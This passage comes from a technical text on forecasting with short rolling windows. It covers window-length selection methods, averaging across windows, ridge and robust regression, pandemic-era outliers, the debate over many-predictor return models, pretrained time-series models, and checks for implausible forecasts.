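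*Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2011) derives the same expression for a level that jumps at random dates. In this model $q$ is the probability of a jump times its variance, so a 4% chance of a jump with variance 1 gives the same best fixed length as a small step of variance 0.04 every period. *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* (Hirano and Wright, 2018) obtains a large-sample version for regressions whose coefficients all drift at comparable rates. The number of coefficients multiplies both terms, so it cancels and the square root stays the same. It does not cancel in short windows, because estimation error there grows more than proportionally with the number of coefficients.

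### Selecting a length from the data

Pesaran and Timmermann propose five methods for a forecaster who knows neither the date nor the size of a break. All of them set a minimum window length, which should be at least two to three times the number of coefficients.

- **Post-break window.** Estimate the date of the last break with a statistical test, and use only later data.
- **Trade-off.** Estimate the size of the break and the noise variance on either side as well, and calculate from them how much older data to include.
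- **Cross-validation.** Hold back the most recent observations, say 25 out of 100. For each possible starting date, forecast every held-back observation using the data from that start up to the previous date. Pick the start with the lowest MSE and estimate the final model from there to the present.
- **Weighted average.** Keep the forecasts from all the starting dates, and weight each by the inverse of its MSE in the held-back period.
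- **Equal average.** Give every starting date the same weight, which requires no held-back data.

The comparison used 5,000 simulated series per design and a regression on the series' own last value and one other predictor. The table gives each method's squared error relative to estimation on the full sample, for series of 100 observations with a change after the 75th. The last three methods do not use an estimated break date here.

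| Change | Post-break | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Weighted average | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Noise standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

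A large break is easy to date, so dropping the earlier data works well. When the break is small, the equal average does better because it needs no date. The trade-off method would be optimal if the forecaster knew the break, but it does slightly worse than the plain post-break window after both changes in the coefficient because it relies on more estimates. Cross-validation was at a disadvantage in this design because, with 25 observations held back and a minimum window of 10, no candidate window could start after observation 65, so all of them included data from before the break. Holding back fewer observations would allow later starts but make the comparison between windows noisier.

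Hirano and Wright analyse that noise for changes too small for any test to detect reliably. They find that the length chosen by cross-validation varies widely from sample to sample and is often the shortest or longest one allowed. They propose Laplace cross-validation, which takes a weighted average of all the starting dates instead of picking the one with the lowest error. Each date's weight is proportional to $\exp(-C/(2\hat\sigma^2))$, where $C$ is the sum of squared errors in the held-back period and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance. Suppose windows of 20, 40 and 60 have sums of 40, 42 and 44, and the noise variance is 4. Ordinary cross-validation picks 20. The normalised Laplace weights are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, which give a length of 37.

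In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) assume that the coefficients change smoothly. They use a four-step procedure to look for the window length with the smallest squared forecast error given today's predictors, rather than the length that did best on average in the recent past.

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, use the full sample.
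2. Otherwise, choose a pilot window by cross-validation. Within it, regress the outcome on the predictors and on the predictors multiplied by time. This lets each coefficient follow a straight line, and the forecaster takes its value at the end of the line.
3. Combine these end values with today's predictors to get a pilot forecast.
4. Fit an ordinary regression for each candidate length, and choose the length whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast.

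The pilot forecast is used in place of the unknown best forecast because it lets each coefficient follow a straight line over time, which removes most of the bias from gradual change. But the pilot regression has twice as many coefficients to estimate, so its forecast is noisy, and a candidate window's forecast can come closest to it by chance. The candidate windows range from $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ to $4\,T^{2/3}$ observations for a sample of $T$, or from about 51 to 137 when $T$ is 200. The exponent of two thirds comes from the result on the best window length under smooth change, and it means that a sample eight times as long needs a window four times as long.

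*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the procedure to models whose predictors are factors, a few series that summarise a large set of variables. The forecaster has to estimate the factors too, so the window affects both the coefficients and the predictors. The method first builds a pilot forecast that allows the coefficients and the factors' links to the individual variables to change over time. For each candidate length, it then extracts the factors again, re-estimates the regression and compares the forecast with the pilot. In simulations with 100 variables, 100 dates and smooth change, the RMSE was 0.57 times its full-sample value, against 0.69 times when the selection step treated the factors as known. The evidence comes only from simulations with large changes, in which one coefficient tripled over the sample and the constant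 rose fivefold.

All these methods target the squared error of a forecast of the mean. In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) choose windows for forecasts of extreme losses, such as value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. They look for the longest window still compatible with recent data. To test a window of length $k$, they measure, for each shorter candidate length $i$, how much worse the estimate from the last $k$ observations fits the last $i$ observations than the estimate from those $i$ alone. For a mean under squared loss, this excess is the squared difference between the two averages.

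Some excess will appear even if nothing has changed. To set a threshold, they resample the last $i$ observations many times, re-estimate each time, and record how much worse the resampled estimates fit the original observations. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these excesses. They reject the long window if its excess is above the threshold in any comparison. Each comparison has roughly a 10% chance of a false rejection in large samples, so a long window tested many times can be rejected even when the data are stable.

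### Averaging and declining weights

When the curve of loss against window length is noisy, the single length chosen from it can be a poor one. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, study the alternative of averaging one model's forecasts from several windows. In the example with the shift of 1, windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 add 0.80, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.66 to the squared error. The equal-weighted average of the four forecasts adds 0.33, less than the best single window.

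The reason is the weight each observation receives. The last five observations are in all four windows and get 9.4% each, the five before them get 4.4% each, the next ten 1.9% each and the oldest twenty 0.6% each. Old data have 31% of the total weight, spread over 30 observations, so they reduce the noise more than three old observations with full weight would. If the level had never shifted, the average would add 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the window of 40.

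Pesaran and Pick also find that averaging forecasts across windows can help much more than it hurts. They use 100 observations and windows whose lengths increase by one observation at a time. Compared with using the whole sample, averaging raises the mean squared forecast error by less than 1% of the noise variance when there is no shift. When the level has shifted by one noise standard deviation, averaging lowers the error by 19% to 39% of the noise variance, depending on the date of the break and the shortest window. Averaging also beats a single window that starts at an estimated break date, unless the shift is about one standard deviation or more.

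Averaging forecasts does not remove the effect of an extreme one. If the autoregressive forecast of 48.1 from the three-value window were averaged with nine forecasts of 10.7, the result would be 14.4, well above anything in the series. The minimum window length therefore also matters when forecasts are averaged.

Declining weights have a similar effect and require only one estimation. The forecaster multiplies each observation's weight by a constant $\gamma$ below one for every period of age, then estimates by weighted least squares. In a long series, a weighted mean with $\gamma=0.9$ has the same noise variance as an equally weighted mean of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)=19$ observations. In the shift example, this weighted mean adds 0.33 to the squared error, the same as the average of four windows. An unusual observation also loses weight gradually, whereas in a rolling window it keeps its full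 weight until it drops out.

The forecaster still has to choose $\gamma$. Values of 0.8 and 0.95 both add 0.46. For a level that drifts as a random walk, Eklund and colleagues find that declining weights do best and rolling windows second. An equal average over every possible window comes third, because it includes very long windows and its error keeps growing with the sample. If the drift never stops, an average over windows therefore needs a maximum window length as well as a minimum.

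Hirano and Wright's simulations compare most of these methods. The next table shows the added squared error as a percentage of the noise variance for forecasts of a level from 100 observations. The first column follows from the formulas above and assumes that the forecaster knows the best length.

| Level | Best length known | Estimated break date | Cross-validation | Laplace | Inoue and colleagues | Declining weights |
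|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Shift of one standard deviation after observation 75 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Random walk, step standard deviation 0.05 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Under gradual drift, the last three methods come close to what a forecaster who knew $q$ could achieve with a window of 35. Laplace cross-validation does well until a large break occurs late in the sample, when its averaging keeps the window much too long. Declining weights are sensitive to autocorrelated noise when the forecaster estimates $\gamma$, as here, from a model of a drifting level plus independent noise. When the noise was autocorrelated with a coefficient of 0.7, the figure for a constant level rose from 2.2 to 15.2, presumably because the model treated persistent noise as drift.

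### When a short window pays

Evidence from real data is mixed. Eklund and colleagues cite a comparison by Clark and McCracken that combined results over all models, horizons and variables. Fixed rolling windows consistently ranked among the worst methods, as did discounted least squares, which gives older observations less weight. Averaging across models and pulling coefficients towards fixed values ranked among the best.

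Hirano and Wright fitted an AR(1) to each of 210 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2017 and compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts from several methods of choosing the window with those from the full sample. Cross-validation raised the RMSE by 1.7% on average, and starting the window at a single estimated break raised it by 3.7%. Laplace cross-validation lowered it by 0.5%. A method that could also select no break did so for 68% of the series, and its average RMSE was the same as that of the full sample. Choosing a window therefore improved forecasts little, if at all, for a typical macroeconomic series and a two-coefficient model.

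The gains are larger where tests show that coefficients change. Inoue and colleagues forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014 and compared their selected windows with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth one quarter ahead, the selected windows often lowered the RMSE, by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation they hardly helped at short horizons, probably because tests of constant coefficients found instability in the output equations but mostly not in the inflation equations. The method also did less well in the recession of 2007–09, which Inoue and colleagues suggest may be due to a single outlier.

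A medium-length window can forecast better than a very short or a very long one. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, Hassler and Pohle (2019) forecast inflation and realised volatility, two series in which shocks die out slowly, and found that a medium-sized rolling window seemed to work best. In Pesaran and Pick's forecasts of weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, 15-week windows had a higher average RMSE than windows of 85 or 156 weeks. Averaging the forecasts from ten windows within the last 156 weeks did no better than using the single 85-week window, so most of the average's advantage over the 15-week window came from using more data.

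Short windows do better in some markets. Li and colleagues forecast the risk of daily losses on the S&P 500 from the end of 2006 to October 2025. Among fixed windows, 250 days gave an average loss score of 2.36 (lower is better), compared with 2.41 for 500 days, 2.42 for 750 and 2.44 for the full history. Their adaptive window scored 2.26, but an earlier adaptive method did better in 2008 and during the pandemic, and a fixed window of 750 days did better around the tariff announcements of 2025. For electricity prices, Fezzi and Mosetti found that simple regressions can do well even on very short samples.

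The ratio $\sigma^2/q$ explains much of this disagreement. Market volatility can double within weeks, so $q$ is large relative to the noise and old data soon become misleading. The coefficients of a quarterly autoregression usually change slowly relative to the noise, which favours a long window. Data frequency also matters, because a year of daily data supplies 250 observations, whereas 40 quarterly observations cover ten years, during which the economy may change a good deal. A short window also works better for a simple model than for one with many coefficients.

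### A working sequence

A forecaster with a given model and series can proceed as follows.

1. **Set the minimum length.** Count the coefficients, including the constant. Two to three times that number is a bare floor, because the formula in $W$ and $p$ still gives a large estimation error there. For a model with four predictors, 20 observations is a more sensible minimum.
2. **Choose a grid of lengths.** Space them by a constant ratio, since doubling the best length costs about as much as halving it. With 300 observations, the grid might be 20, 30, 45, 70, 100 and 150, plus an expanding window.
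3. **Score every length on the same dates.** In this example, all forecasts would start at observation 151, the first date for which the longest rolling window is full. If the dates differed between lengths, Hirano and Wright show, differences in noise between the periods would swamp the differences between windows.
4. **Plot average loss against length.** A smooth curve with a clear low point supports a single choice. If several lengths are within a percent or two of each other, the data cannot separate them, and an equal average of their forecasts is safer. Neighbouring lengths share most of their data, so a jagged curve usually means that a few large errors are picking the window. Averaging is again the better choice, after a check of the dates responsible.
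5. **Test the rule on later data.** Fix the grid and the method of choosing or averaging, then apply them at each new date using only the data available by then. The lowest loss on the original plot is too optimistic, because a search over enough lengths will find a good result, even a statistically significant one, by chance.

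## Making estimates from short windows steadier

Sometimes a forecaster has to use a short window, for example because a product has been on sale for only twenty weeks or because a break has made all earlier data misleading. In these cases, shrinkage brings in information from outside the window, and robust regression limits the effect of any single observation.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared slopes. With one predictor and an unpenalised constant, the slope is

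$$\hat\phi_\lambda=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2+\lambda}.$$

The penalty enlarges the divisor. For the window 10.0, 10.1, 12.0, least squares divides 0.095 by 0.005, and a penalty of 0.1 raises the divisor to 0.105.

| Penalty | Slope | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 48.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.33 | 23.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 11.1 |

When the window moves on to 10.1, 12.0, 10.3, the divisor is 1.805, so adding a penalty of 0.1 to it changes the slope only from −0.89 to −0.85. Ridge regression changes the estimate most when the predictors have little spread.

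The penalty also keeps the slope from exceeding $\sqrt{\sum(y_i-\bar y)^2}/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, however close together the predictor values are. For the first window and a penalty of 0.1, this limit is 2.1. Ordinary outcomes can therefore no longer produce a huge coefficient when the predictor values barely differ, which is how heavy tails arose in least squares.

With several predictors, ridge regression shrinks the estimates most for combinations of predictors that vary little. In the earlier example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.95 and 20 observations, a penalty of 1 keeps 97.5% of the least-squares estimate for their sum but only half of the estimate for their difference, which varies much less. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these shares plus one for the constant, which is about 2.5 here, compared with 3 without a penalty. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting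 in Equity Return Prediction* uses this measure to show that counting predictors can mislead: 1,000 predictors with a penalty of a billion have about one effective degree of freedom, while 15 unpenalised predictors and a constant have 16.

The penalty's effect depends on the units of the predictors, so forecasters usually divide each predictor by its standard deviation first. Calculating that standard deviation from the short window itself can undo the protection, because the rescaled predictor then always has the same spread and the penalty no longer shrinks the slope more when the original spread is tiny. In the three-value window, a penalty of 0.1 would then lower the slope only from 19 to 17.3, and the forecast would still be 44.7. Calculating the standard deviation from a longer history avoids this.

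### What to shrink towards

A ridge penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for the slope that the forecaster chooses before looking at the window. Suppose the prior is normal with mean $\phi_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. With $S$ for the predictor's sum of squares around its mean, the updated estimate is

$$\frac{S\hat\phi+\lambda\phi_0}{S+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

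Ordinary ridge regression is the case $\phi_0=0$. With a noise variance of 1, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 3.2. This is very loose for the slope of a stable autoregression, which must lie between −1 and 1. A prior standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 4.

With a penalty of 4, the three-value window has almost no influence on the slope, and the target largely determines the forecast. The forecast is 11.1 with a target of 0, 12.1 with 0.5 and 13.0 with 1. A target of 0 suits series such as share returns, where past values are of little help in predicting the next one. Macroeconomists often use a target of 1 for the effect of a series' own last value and 0 for everything else, because many economic series behave roughly like random walks. If the constant is not shrunk, a target of 1 produces the latest value plus the average change in the window, so a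 forecaster who wants to shrink towards the naive forecast has to shrink the constant to 0 as well.

The target can also come from data, for example the coefficient estimated on the full history or the average coefficient across similar products or companies. Old data then set the starting point, and the short window moves the estimate away from it only as far as the recent evidence warrants. This is often better than discarding the old data, provided that the coefficients have not changed drastically.

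Unlike ridge, the lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, report earlier findings that lasso and ridge forecast about equally well with many macroeconomic predictors, but that the lasso's selection of predictors is unstable. Macroeconomic series move together, so the lasso can easily swap one for another. In the paper's own forecasts of unemployment one month ahead, shrinkage was essential, while allowing for nonlinear effects improved accuracy only a little.

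### Setting the penalty with little data

If the true slope differs from the target by $\delta$ and the predictors are fixed, a penalty of $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ minimises the expected squared error of the slope estimate. This penalty does not depend on the window length, so the forecaster need not choose a new one at every date. Some software averages the squared errors instead of summing them. The forecaster must then divide the penalty by the number of observations, so a penalty of 4 becomes 0.33 for 12 observations and 0.04 for 100.

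$\delta$ is unknown, and a short window contains little evidence about it. In each 12-month window, *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting* fits the model to 11 months and picks the penalty, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^9$, that best forecasts the twelfth. A single error therefore decides the penalty. With one predictor, the ridge forecast moves steadily from the least-squares forecast to the window mean as the penalty grows, so the procedure picks the smallest or largest penalty unless the outcome falls between those two forecasts. Across 100 random sets of predictors, the median penalty in a typical month was about 4,600 and the mean was 470 million. The frequent choice of the largest penalty may reflect this noisy selection as well as a lack of predictability.

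A longer record of forecasts is a better basis for choosing the penalty. The forecaster runs the rolling loop over earlier dates with several penalties and uses the one with the lowest average loss so far. With 150 earlier dates, the choice is based on 150 errors. When no such record exists, the forecaster can derive a penalty from a plausible range for the slope. Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate the prior variance along with the coefficients.

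When it is unclear how large the penalty should be, setting it too high is safer than setting it too low. Shrinking the slope all the way to the target leaves an error of $\delta$, whereas too small a penalty can leave a far larger error when the predictors lie close together.

### Robust regression

Least squares gives large residuals (the gaps between actual and fitted values) a great deal of influence because it squares them. Huber's loss squares only residuals up to a threshold $k$ and grows linearly beyond it:

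$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le k\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & |r|>k.\end{cases}$$

This is equivalent to weighted least squares in which an observation with residual $r$ has weight 1 if $|r|$ is within the threshold $k$ and $k/|r|$ otherwise. Because the weights depend on the residuals, the computer alternates between updating the weights and refitting the model until the estimates stop changing. A common threshold is 1.345 times a robust estimate of the noise standard deviation, which loses only about 5% of the precision of least squares in large samples with normal noise.

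The ordinary mean of 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0 is 10.7, and the next value was 10.3. Huber's method, with the scale estimated from the median absolute deviation, gives 12.0 a weight of about 0.11 and forecasts 10.15.

Huber's method leaves the autoregression's forecast at 48.1 because the least-squares line passes through both pairs, so both residuals are zero and both weights are one. Every estimator that weights observations only by their residuals has this problem. Robust regression protects against an unusual observation only when the rest of the window is informative enough to show that it is unusual. If the window contains too little information, the forecaster needs shrinkage or more data. Ridge regression does not downweight an unusual observation, which may therefore influence the estimates for as long as it stays in the window. Forecasters who face both problems can add a ridge penalty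 to Huber's loss.

Huber's method also fails when the unusual value is in a predictor and gives the observation high leverage. Such a point has a small residual, so it keeps its full weight. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad observations that can move an estimate without limit. It is about 50% for the median, while a single bad observation is enough for least squares and Huber regression.

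Least trimmed squares fits the line to the half or so of the observations with the smallest squared residuals, which gives it a breakdown point close to 50%. In a short window, this discards data that are already scarce. With four coefficients and 20 observations, the most robust version uses only 12. If those 12 were an ordinary sample, the expected squared error would be about 1.57 times the noise variance, compared with 1.27 times for all 20. MM-estimation recovers much of the lost precision by starting from a highly robust fit and then re-estimating the coefficients, excluding only observations far from that fit.

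In time-series models, one bad value appears in several rows of the regression. A single faulty day affects 23 rows in a HAR model, which is more than half of a 40-row window and exceeds any estimator's breakdown point. So the forecaster has to repair the series before building the predictors.

### Robust smoothing and state-space models

A robust form of exponential smoothing can correct outlying values as they arrive. Ordinary exponential smoothing adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest forecast error to the last forecast. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010) first limit the error, usually to two standard deviations, and also limit the effect of large errors on their estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose the last forecast was 10.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the next value is 12.0, ordinary smoothing forecasts 10.6, while the robust version treats the value as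 10.4 and forecasts 10.12.

However, the robust forecast responds slowly to a genuine change. If the series stayed at 12.0 and the standard deviation remained at 0.2, the robust forecast would need 14 periods to come within 0.4 of the new level, compared with 5 for the ordinary one. Updating the standard deviation shortens the delay because the estimate rises after repeated large errors.

Exponential smoothing is a state-space model, which describes each observation as a hidden state plus noise. The Kalman filter estimates the state from the observations so far. Crevits and Croux (2019) made the estimation of such models robust in two ways. One applies Huber's loss to the forecast errors, and the other drops a fixed share of the largest errors.

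Shankar, Wilms and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation*, instead allow a separate shift at each date and penalise each nonzero shift. Their method estimates the model, flags the dates whose forecast errors exceed a threshold, treats them as missing and estimates the model again, usually for 10 to 20 rounds. It compares about 20 thresholds and selects one using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of flagged dates.

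They tested the method on 200 simulated series per design, with outliers on 10% of the dates. The table shows errors in the estimated observation-noise variances for series of 1,000 dates, relative to an estimator that knows which dates are outliers.

| Design | Mean shift | Huber | Trimmed | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.03 | 2.86 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Outliers 5 units away | 1.16 | 2.63 | 3.11 | 7.70 |
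| Distant cluster of outliers | 1.02 | 10.63 | 4.87 | 83.38 |

The mean-shift method's advantage is greatest for distant outliers, which it removes completely. When the outliers were only 5 units away, Huber's method estimated the persistence of the series about as well, with relative errors of 1.12 and 1.11. The results are less informative about short windows because the smallest samples had 100 dates. The mean-shift method also flagged too many good observations in the smaller samples.

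Rejecting values in live forecasting can also set off a chain of rejections, because the filter does not update after a rejection and the next good value may then look wrong too. Shankar and colleagues double the variance of the estimated state after each rejection, which makes the filter quicker to accept a new level. When all the new data were clean, their robust filter's forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary filter's.

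### The observations of 2020

The pandemic produced extreme values that were real, not recording errors. US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April. In a five-year rolling window, that jump affected the estimates until 2025.

In *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) studied a model that regresses each of several monthly series on past values of all of them. They kept the coefficients constant but let the noise become much larger in March, April and May 2020 and then decline gradually, and they estimated the size of the increase from the data. A month with ten times the usual noise standard deviation receives one hundredth of the usual weight. They found that dropping the pandemic months could be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but not for forecasting, because a model estimated without those months vastly understated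 the uncertainty about the future.

Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens used vector autoregressions that let volatility change slowly and also let noise jump for a single date. The forecaster does not have to name the unusual dates. The models' probability forecasts were much less sensitive to extreme data than those of standard models. The model with both features fitted best during the pandemic and in earlier volatile periods, and over the longer historical record it forecast at least as well as a model with slowly changing volatility alone.

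These models had decades of other data, which a short window lacks. In a 24-month window ending in December 2020, ten months fall in the pandemic. Giving them little weight leaves 14 months for estimation, so the forecaster needs more shrinkage. Down-weighting past months also does not make the current predictors any less extreme. A forecast made from April 2020 values had very high leverage, even if its coefficients were estimated entirely on earlier data.

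### Twelve months and thousands of predictors

A ridge penalty lets a forecaster fit far more predictors than observations. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that forecasters of the US stock market should do so. Its best-known design forecasts the next month's return from a 12-month window, after turning 15 common predictors, such as the dividend yield and inflation, into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features.

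In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) argues for using far more features than observations. Nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns, and a model with many features can approximate it better than a simple one. Such a model is also well past the peak in forecast variance, which occurs when the number of features equals the number of observations. Kelly, who works at Yale and the investment firm AQR, also stresses that a strategy can be profitable when R-squared is poor. In the theory, even then, adding features raises the expected return of a strategy that invests in proportion to the forecast.

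In data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 (average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation). Its alpha, the part of the return that market exposure does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. Kelly and co-authors report the same pattern for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examines the version without a penalty and asks what the forecast consists of. When features outnumber observations, the minimum-norm forecast is

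$$\hat r_{t+1}=w_t'r_t,\qquad w_t'=z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1},$$

where $r_t$ holds the 12 past returns, $Z$ the features that preceded them and $z_t$ the current features. The forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns, with weights that depend only on the features. A past month gets a larger weight when its predictors resemble today's. Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so the most similar months in a 12-month window are usually the latest ones. The weights are also larger when the predictors have been calm. The result resembles a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen, with larger positions in quiet periods.

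Nagel compared this strategy with a simple rule that gives the 12 past returns linearly declining weights and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. The table gives the t-statistics of alpha.

| Data | 12,000 features | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 2.42 | 3.68 |
| Artificial returns that tend to reverse | −1.84 | −4.10 |
| Predictors with randomly flipped shocks | 2.16 | 3.68 |

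In the actual data, controlling for the simple rule lowered the large model's alpha by about two thirds, and the remainder was not statistically significant. When returns tended to reverse, a model that had learned from its window should have stopped following momentum, but the strategy kept buying after rises and lost money. Randomly flipping the signs of the predictors' shocks destroyed much of the information in their direction but kept their persistence and volatility. Performance hardly changed after this flipping.

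Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. Their strongest empirical argument is a placebo test with artificial predictors as persistent as the real ones. If persistence alone explained the results, these predictors should have worked too, but they did not. Nagel answers that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removed the timing component of the strategy. The test with flipped signs keeps that component, but it cannot rule out that the predictors' volatility itself contains information about returns.

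The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting*, which adds the constant that the original design omitted. Without a penalty, the model's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.18 over 1931–2020, but this fell to 1.46 after controlling for a strategy based on the 12-month average return. The paper also replaced the predictors with randomly chosen blocks from other periods, and the real predictors' Sharpe ratio was only at the 33rd percentile of the random results. The 12-month average was a useful timing signal before 1975 but not afterwards, which would explain why the large model's success also faded.

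Large models may still be useful. Nagel expects a model with many predictors and suitable shrinkage to beat an artificially small one when there is enough data. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates a lower bound on how predictable returns are, since a fitted model can miss some of that predictability. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) builds portfolios from 180-month windows and finds that selecting a few features from a very large set eventually achieves a higher Sharpe ratio than using them all. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) recommends choosing the model and the window length together.

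Nagel's argument is the stronger one for the 12-month design. Strong shrinkage makes forecasts from thousands of predictors stable, but the evidence does not show that the model learned a relationship between predictors and returns from 12 observations. Forecasters who use such a model should compare it with simple averages of the same 12 outcomes.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained models, also called time-series foundation models, do not estimate coefficients from the window. Developers train a neural network once on a very large collection of series, and its coefficients stay fixed when a user supplies recent history to get a forecast. This avoids dividing by a small spread, and the training collection acts much like a prior.

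*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes one such family. The smaller model has 102 million parameters and was trained on 89 real datasets and several kinds of artificial series. It reads up to 8,192 past values in blocks of 32, so a history of 20 observations fills less than one block and the software pads the rest. The model rescales the history by its mean and standard deviation and compresses large values. Its fixed coefficients do not guarantee plausible forecasts, because unusual observations can still affect the forecast through the rescaling. Reversing the compression also magnifies large outputs, so an output of 3 becomes 10 standard deviations and an output of 4 becomes 27.

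Models have high average accuracy on public benchmarks, but these results are weak evidence of their accuracy on short histories. On GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks, the best model in the comparison, TimesFM-3.0, had a scaled absolute error one third lower than that of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. The larger t0 model's error was 31% lower than that of the same seasonal forecast. But only one of the tasks uses quarterly data and one uses yearly data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained models on 50 little-used datasets in a benchmark called TIME, but removed series that were too short for their frequency.

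Qiao and colleagues chose unfamiliar data because the models were probably trained on older public datasets. The same problem can affect any rolling evaluation on historical data, since a model released in 2026 may have been trained on the outcomes of 2015. The fairest test uses dates after the model's training data ends, gives the model only the last 20 or 50 observations at each date, and compares its forecasts with those of a ridge regression and a simple average given the same history.

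## Catching implausible forecasts before they are used

Shrinkage and robust regression make extreme forecasts rarer but do not eliminate them. A person would reject the forecast of 48.1 at a glance, but a program that produces hundreds of forecasts needs explicit rules to catch such values. These rules can use only information available before the outcome is known.

### Checks on the estimate

The first check is leverage, which measures how far today's predictors lie from those in the window. Leverage within the window averages $p/W$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients, including the constant. Textbooks commonly flag an observation at two or three times that average, which gives a limit of 0.4 to 0.6 for four coefficients and 20 observations. For forecasts, a limit of 1 has a more direct justification, because at that leverage estimation error adds as much variance as the noise does.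 In the small series, leverage is 761 for the forecast of 48.1 and about 32 for the forecast of 16.9 from the four-value window. On the next four dates it is between 0.40 and 0.71.

Low leverage today does not guarantee a sound estimate. On the date after the forecast of 16.9, today's leverage is only 0.40, but a single pair, (12.0, 10.3), largely determines the fit. The largest leverage inside the window is therefore worth recording as well.

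The condition number is calculated from the predictors in the window alone. It is their standard deviation in the direction in which they vary most, divided by their standard deviation in the direction in which they vary least. For two predictors with equal variance and a correlation of $r$, it is $\sqrt{(1+r)/(1-r)}$, which is 6.2 at a correlation of 0.95, 14 at 0.99 and reaches 30 at about 0.998. A common rule of thumb treats 30 as a sign of serious collinearity whatever the number of observations, but the same condition number does more harm in a window of 20 observations than in one of 2,000. A better limit comes from the forecaster's own records, such as the 99th percentile of the condition numbers in earlier windows.

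A high condition number is dangerous only if today's predictors lie in a direction in which the predictors barely varied during the window, and leverage shows whether they do. If the forecaster rescales the predictors first, the standard deviations should come from a longer history, as in ridge regression. With only one predictor, the condition number is always 1, so the forecaster has to compare the predictor's spread in the window with its usual spread. If an indicator of rare events is zero throughout the window, the condition number is infinite, and dropping the indicator is safer than accepting whichever of the many solutions the software returns.

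Jumps in the coefficients from one window to the next are another warning. Neighbouring windows differ by one observation at each end, so the estimates should change slowly. When a rolling mean moves forward one date, it changes by the difference between the new value and the dropped one, divided by the window length $W$. If the noise is independent, the standard deviation of this change is $\sqrt{2/W}$ times the standard error of the mean, or 0.32 standard errors for a window of 20 and 0.18 for a window of 60. The same ratio holds approximately for regression slopes. In a window of 20, a change of one standard error is therefore about three times the usual size and worth checking.

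A jump in the coefficients may come too late to prevent the bad forecast. In the four-value windows, the slope falls from 2.93 to −0.35 one date after the forecast of 16.9, when the estimate is already returning to a plausible value. The pattern of changes still helps identify the cause. A structural break usually moves the coefficients over many dates, as new observations gradually replace old ones. Abrupt jumps suggest a single influential observation, and refitting the model without it shows how much the estimates depend on it.

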